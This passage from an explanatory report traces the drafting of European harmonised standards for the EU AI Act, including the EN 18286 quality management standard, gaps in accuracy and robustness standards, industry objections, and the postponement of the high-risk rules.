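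The missing framework is now prEN 18285. DIN describes it as a document for providers of high-risk systems, while StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework* says it is primarily for people who develop and run certification schemes. DIN's description fits the Act better, because most providers of the high-risk systems in Annex III assess themselves. Biometric systems, the annex's first category, need an outside assessor when the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications are unavailable, according to VDE, the German electrical engineering association. SC 42 is drafting guidance for certification schemes, ISO/IEC 42007, with comments accepted until 3 November, according to DIN's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026).

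### Which gaps remain

Enquiry deadlines can differ between listings. For the risk standard, CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gave the end of July 2026, while DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gave 11 November for Germany. The table shows the latest listed stage of each document.

| Subject | Document | Latest listed stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German enquiry ended 11 November 2026 | DIN |
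| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft dated November 2026 | DIN |
| Dataset quality | prEN 18284 | Project open, no public draft listed | DIN |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft dated January 2027 | DIN |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry ended 7 October 2026 | DIN |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed | DIN |
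| Computer vision accuracy | prEN 18281 | Enquiry opened 19 March 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| Other accuracy tasks | ISO/IEC 4213 | Under development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project opened 4 August 2026, no draft listed | DIN |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
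| Testing | ISO/IEC 42119 series | Under development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

The lack of general thresholds for accuracy and robustness is the most important open gap, since neither the accuracy project nor the robustness project has a public draft. Non-neural systems also depend on the robustness project. Some smaller gaps have no obvious project to fill them. Portail Qualité's overview of major projects includes no robustness taxonomy for language or vision, and nothing on the competence of AI auditors. JTC 21 published a competence standard, EN 18274, in 2026, but it is for AI ethicists.

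### The January 2023 testing proposal

Eight months before he presented the gap list, Holoyad had suggested two testing projects to the same ETSI committee. One was about machine learning in communications networks, for tasks such as predicting traffic or controlling transmission power. His table, based on a document from an ITU focus group, matches these tasks with learning methods, but the column for "criteria to be tested" is empty.

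The other suggestion, taken from the handbook that Holoyad co-wrote, was broader. It proposed testing AI at five levels: the data, the AI model, embedded components such as user interfaces, the integration of the system, and the entire system. Testers would check each level against nine criteria:

- safety and security
- explainability
- transparency
- dependability
- precision
- maintainability
- fairness
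- autonomy and human control
- accountability.

That makes 45 combinations, but the slide doesn't describe a test for any of them. For example, a tester checking the CV-ranking tool for fairness at the data level might find that the training data contain 6,000 applications from men and 4,000 from women, and that the company invited 1,800 of the men and 800 of the women to interviews. The invitation rates are 30% and 20%, so women were two-thirds as likely as men to be invited. The tester would next compare men and women with similar qualifications. If the difference persisted, the company would need to correct the data or justify using them.

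The table doesn't give a threshold for deciding whether a ratio of two-thirds counts as a failure. A system that passed this test could still be unfair at the other levels. For example, the model might penalise career breaks, which are more common among women, or the interface might show recruiters only the top ten names. The table is a useful checklist of places to look for problems, but each cell would need a measure, a threshold and a procedure before a laboratory could use it.

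ETSI's testing committee has since produced TR 103 910, a report that sets out test methods and quality criteria for supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. ETSI also lists TR 104 119, on documenting AI systems, and TS 104 008, on continuous auditing. The overlap with Holoyad's suggestion is too general to show that the committee adopted it. These documents don't bring a presumption of conformity with the Act, because the Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI.

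## What did he report about international standards and deadlines?

In June 2023 Holoyad told ETSI's testing committee that JTC 21 was developing most of its AI standards in parallel with SC 42, and that it planned to write its own where the international texts did not match the AI Act. He gave 30 April 2025 as the deadline. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard written for the Act, on quality management, in July 2026, more than a year late. That month the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

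### Three routes to a European standard

JTC 21 can produce a European standard in three ways, which differ in who writes the text and how far European experts can shape it:

- **Adoption:** JTC 21 takes over an international standard, unchanged or with amendments. In June 2023 Holoyad listed two candidates, ISO/IEC 12791 on treating unwanted bias in machine learning and ISO/IEC 8183 on the data life cycle.
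- **Parallel development:** the European and international committees work on one text at the same time, and it becomes a standard at both levels. The committee's leaders gave logging and the accuracy of language systems as examples in CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024).
- **Homegrown standards:** JTC 21 writes the text itself. Holoyad's examples were a checklist for AI risk management and the document on "AI trustworthiness characterisation".

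The first two routes rely on agreements between the European and international bodies. The best known is the Vienna Agreement of 1991 between ISO and CEN. Under it, one organisation leads the drafting, and the members of both vote on the same text in parallel. The European Commission explains that such agreements let European standards refer to international ones or adopt them in full.

This saves experts from writing everything twice and spares companies two conflicting standards. But an international committee has to satisfy countries outside the EU, and an American or Japanese expert has little reason to accept a clause that only EU law requires.

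Speed was another reason to start from international texts. In February 2024 the leaders of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 asked how they could build solid standards in two years instead of the usual three to five. Their first answer was to adopt or adapt ISO/IEC standards and work with ETSI.

The plan kept changing. Holoyad's June list of projects was labelled "mostly parallel development", but it included the risk checklist and the trustworthiness document, which he called homegrown on his last slide. Logging was still planned for parallel development in February 2024, but a European draft, Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework, now covers the Act's logging requirements.

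### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest example of an international standard that did not fit the Act. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a similar-sounding quality management system.

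Holoyad reported that JTC 21 had become involved in ISO/IEC 42001 too late. He said there was "no opportunity to adopt our suggested changes to align with Art. 17" and no time to add technical depth on subjects such as post-market monitoring, in which a provider collects and analyses data on how its system performs after the sale.

These points came from Tatjana Evas's plenary talk, so the suggested changes may have come from the committee, or from the Commission side, since Evas co-wrote the JRC's brief on AI Act standards with Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues. Nothing on the slide indicates that Holoyad drafted any of the changes.

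Adam Leon Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article on the European draft, that ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. That was only six months after Holoyad's briefing, so the timing was tight. But earlier involvement would probably not have solved the whole problem, because the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act. The experts would have been aligning an international standard with a text that could still change.

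The two texts also have different purposes. Article 17 requires a provider to document, among other things:

- a strategy for complying with the Act
- procedures for design, testing and data management
- a risk management system
- post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents
- who is accountable for what.

ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that develops or uses AI, anywhere in the world. Willy Tadema, a Dutch government consultant who works on the European standards, compares it with the new European standard, EN 18286, in the interview *Compliance You Cannot Demonstrate Is Compliance You Do Not Have*. The main differences are these:

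| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Purpose | General management of AI | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Focus | The organisation | Each high-risk system, throughout its life cycle |
| Life-cycle measures | Partly controls that the organisation selects | Binding requirements |

If the company that sells the CV-ranking tool has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, that is evidence that it manages its AI work in an orderly way. An inspector checking whether the tool itself complies with the Act needs more specific evidence, such as the test results for the version on sale, the decision to release it and the name of the person responsible.

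Post-market monitoring shows the same difference. Suppose 30% of female applicants passed the tool's filter when the company tested it, but only 18% pass a year later at the employers using it. The company will notice the drop only if it has arranged to receive those figures, and it will act only if someone has the job of reading them. A general commitment to monitor AI would not specify either arrangement.

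### How EN 18286 answers the mismatch

In February 2024, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 still listed ISO/IEC 42001 among the international standards it was adopting or adapting. According to Smith, the European Commission's AI Office indicated three months later that the standard was not fully aligned with the final Act. The Commission says it requested a new standard because the "goals and definitions" of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system the Act requires.

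That objection is more fundamental than the one on Holoyad's slide. An amendment could have added the missing detail on post-market monitoring, but a different goal affects the whole document.

EN 18286 keeps the form of a management standard but changes what "quality" means. In the ISO 9000 series, a product's quality depends on how well it satisfies customers and others with a stake in it. Tadema explains that in EN 18286, quality means compliance with the AI Act. Risk in the standard means harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has one set of definitions for management systems and another for terms relating to the Act.

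A provider following the standard starts with a compliance strategy. The provider decides how far to use harmonised standards to meet the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and documents the measures that satisfy each one. It also determines whether it may assess the system itself or needs an outside body to do so.

That first decision is largely theoretical for now, because the harmonised standards for risk management, data, human oversight and the rest are still drafts or open projects. A provider that sets up its quality system today has to justify its own measures.

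EN 18286 also has a long clause on building and running the AI system, with requirements for each stage of the life cycle, for data management, for systems that continue to learn and for product documentation. An annex maps EN 18286 to ISO/IEC 42001, and according to Tadema the entire clause corresponds to one much narrower subclause of the international standard. ISO/IEC 42001 covers some of the same topics in its own annex, but as controls that an organisation can select.

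Tadema regards the two standards as complementary and thinks that a mature AI management system based on ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company a head start. People often mistakenly believe that the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate brings a presumption of conformity.

Even for EN 18286, the scope of that presumption is not entirely clear. The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15, but not Article 17. Smith wrote that the standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS was more confident and expected a presumption for any requirements that the standard's annex on the Act lists as covered. A company would need to check that annex before relying on the presumption.

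EN 18286 covers one of the ten requested topics, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerated in announcing that the standard "changes everything". But the standard fills the gap that Holoyad reported, and it gives providers a way to organise the evidence that the other nine topics will require.

### The dispute over homegrown standards

In a 2025 position paper, *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* ("Creating competitive AI Act standards"), Bitkom, a German association of more than 2,200 digital companies, argued that many of JTC 21's projects were too detailed. It also argued that homegrown European standards made it harder for companies to use the same procedures in other markets and across industries.

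Bitkom wanted JTC 21 to build on what companies already use. These were ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, and ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894 for risk management. JTC 21 would write only the Act's extra technical requirements, in a form that fits into those systems. Bitkom pointed out that 1.25 million sites worldwide are already certified to ISO 9001. It also asked for fewer projects, and for conformity assessment to follow the documents from ISO's committee on that subject.

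The complaint about cost is reasonable. A company that sells its ranking tool in Germany and Japan may have to maintain an ISO/IEC 42001 system for its Japanese customers and an EN 18286 system for the EU. If the two standards require different records of the same test, the company pays for extra paperwork that doesn't make applicants safer.

The European Commission replies that it prefers international standards where they fit, and that new ones are needed only where international standards don't match the Act's legal requirements. It also funds European experts to join international committees, partly to bring that work closer to EU priorities. Much of this funding comes through StandICT.eu, a programme that has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts. The funding addresses the late involvement Holoyad reported, but it can't make other countries write standards for EU law.

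The Commission has the better argument on quality management. A standard that gives a presumption of conformity has to cover what the law requires. If a company could gain that presumption with a system built around its own objectives, an inspector would have to prove a failure that the standard had never required the company to look for.

Bitkom is more convincing on the method, because extra requirements that fit into existing systems would be easier to apply than a separate system. EN 18286 partly does this through annexes that map its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001. How much duplication remains will depend on how auditors use those annexes.

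Standards developed in Europe also took time. The ones that JTC 21's leaders listed in February 2024, on trustworthiness, risk management and data, were due for publication in 2026. So 14 months before the April 2025 deadline, the committee was already planning to deliver some of the most important standards late.

### The timetable and what happened

Holoyad took the deadline for the standards from Evas's talk. In September he added forecast dates for the Act itself, which he credited to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

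| Milestone | Date he reported in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Political agreement on the Act | Late 2023 | December 2023 |
| Adoption of the Act | Early 2024 | June 2024 |
| Delivery of the standards | 30 April 2025 | First standard adopted on 12 July 2026 |
| Act takes effect | Late 2025 to early 2026 | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The IAPP's forecast for the legislation was fairly accurate. The final Act set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application, about half a year later than expected. The deadline for the standards was much less realistic.

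One reason is that the experts began before the law was finished, working from a standardisation request based on a draft. By 2024 the European Commission had announced that it would revise the request, but it did not issue the version for the final Act until 2025. The Commission says the two requests cover the requirements in Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. JTC 21's leaders had expected the revision to add generative AI and the sustainability of AI, but neither is among the ten topics the Commission now lists.

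Reaching agreement was also slow. Tadema reports that nearly 400 experts contributed to EN 18286 and processed more than 4,000 comments by consensus. The consensus process lets companies, public bodies and civil society object before a text acquires legal weight, but a two-year schedule leaves little time for it.

Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that on 30 October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up the work. The draft of EN 18286 was then going out for comment, and Prickett told compliance managers to expect the final version by the end of 2026. It came about five months sooner. The measures may have helped, but one standard is weak evidence, and the accuracy and robustness projects had to start again in August 2026.

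The citation followed on 14 October 2026, through a Commission decision listed in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would have begun to apply ten weeks earlier.

By then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had moved the rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It had also moved the rules for AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These postponements were 16 and 12 months, while Bitkom had asked for at least 24 months in both cases.

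The regulation cites late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as causes of delay. An earlier proposal would have started the rules only once standards or other support were available. The final version sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but apply even if the standards are not ready.

Postponement is bad for the people the Act protects, because systems already on the market can be exempt. A company may keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new requirements if it lawfully put that type and model on the market before the cut-off date and doesn't significantly change the design. If the CV-ranking company launches its tool shortly before the cut-off, it can go on selling the same version afterwards, while its competitor, launching a month later, has to meet all the requirements.

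The regulation also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the EU's product laws together, which gives the standards bodies more work. These new standards are to build on the AI Act standards already cited, so if the general standards are late, the specialised ones will be too.

The European Union extended a simplified way of meeting Article 17's quality management requirements from the very smallest businesses to all small and medium-sized ones. It also requires the Commission to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the rules apply to the ranking tool, and more than four years after Holoyad reported that post-market monitoring lacked depth.

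Holoyad's 2023 briefings predate the missed deadline, so they don't show what he thinks of the delays.

### Common specifications as a fallback

If the standards bodies don't deliver, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements it sets itself in an implementing act. They bring the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. They are harder to depart from than a standard, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

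In June 2023 Holoyad presented the Parliament's version of this article, again drawing on Evas's talk. It would have allowed common specifications if there were "undue delays", if standards failed to meet the law or the request, or if there were specific concerns about fundamental rights. It would also have required the Commission to write a common specification for reporting the energy that high-risk systems use.

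The final Act kept similar grounds but dropped the obligation on energy. A missed deadline now allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, but only if no cited standard covers the requirement and none is likely within a reasonable time. The Commission can therefore wait as long as it believes a standard is coming.

The European Commission has good reasons to wait. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that technical drafting is the job of the standards bodies and that it may not interfere as long as the result meets the law. To write a common specification for accuracy, its officials would have to settle the questions about measures and thresholds that JTC 21's experts have not settled. Companies might also have to adjust twice, because the Commission must repeal a common specification once it cites a standard on the same requirements.

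The common specifications, which are the fallback, have also been late so far. When the European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, it gave their delay as one of its reasons.

The gap matters more for manufacturers covered by product laws that let them avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. When a product contains high-risk AI, they can use that option only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's technical requirements. A single missing document, on robustness for example, would rule it out.
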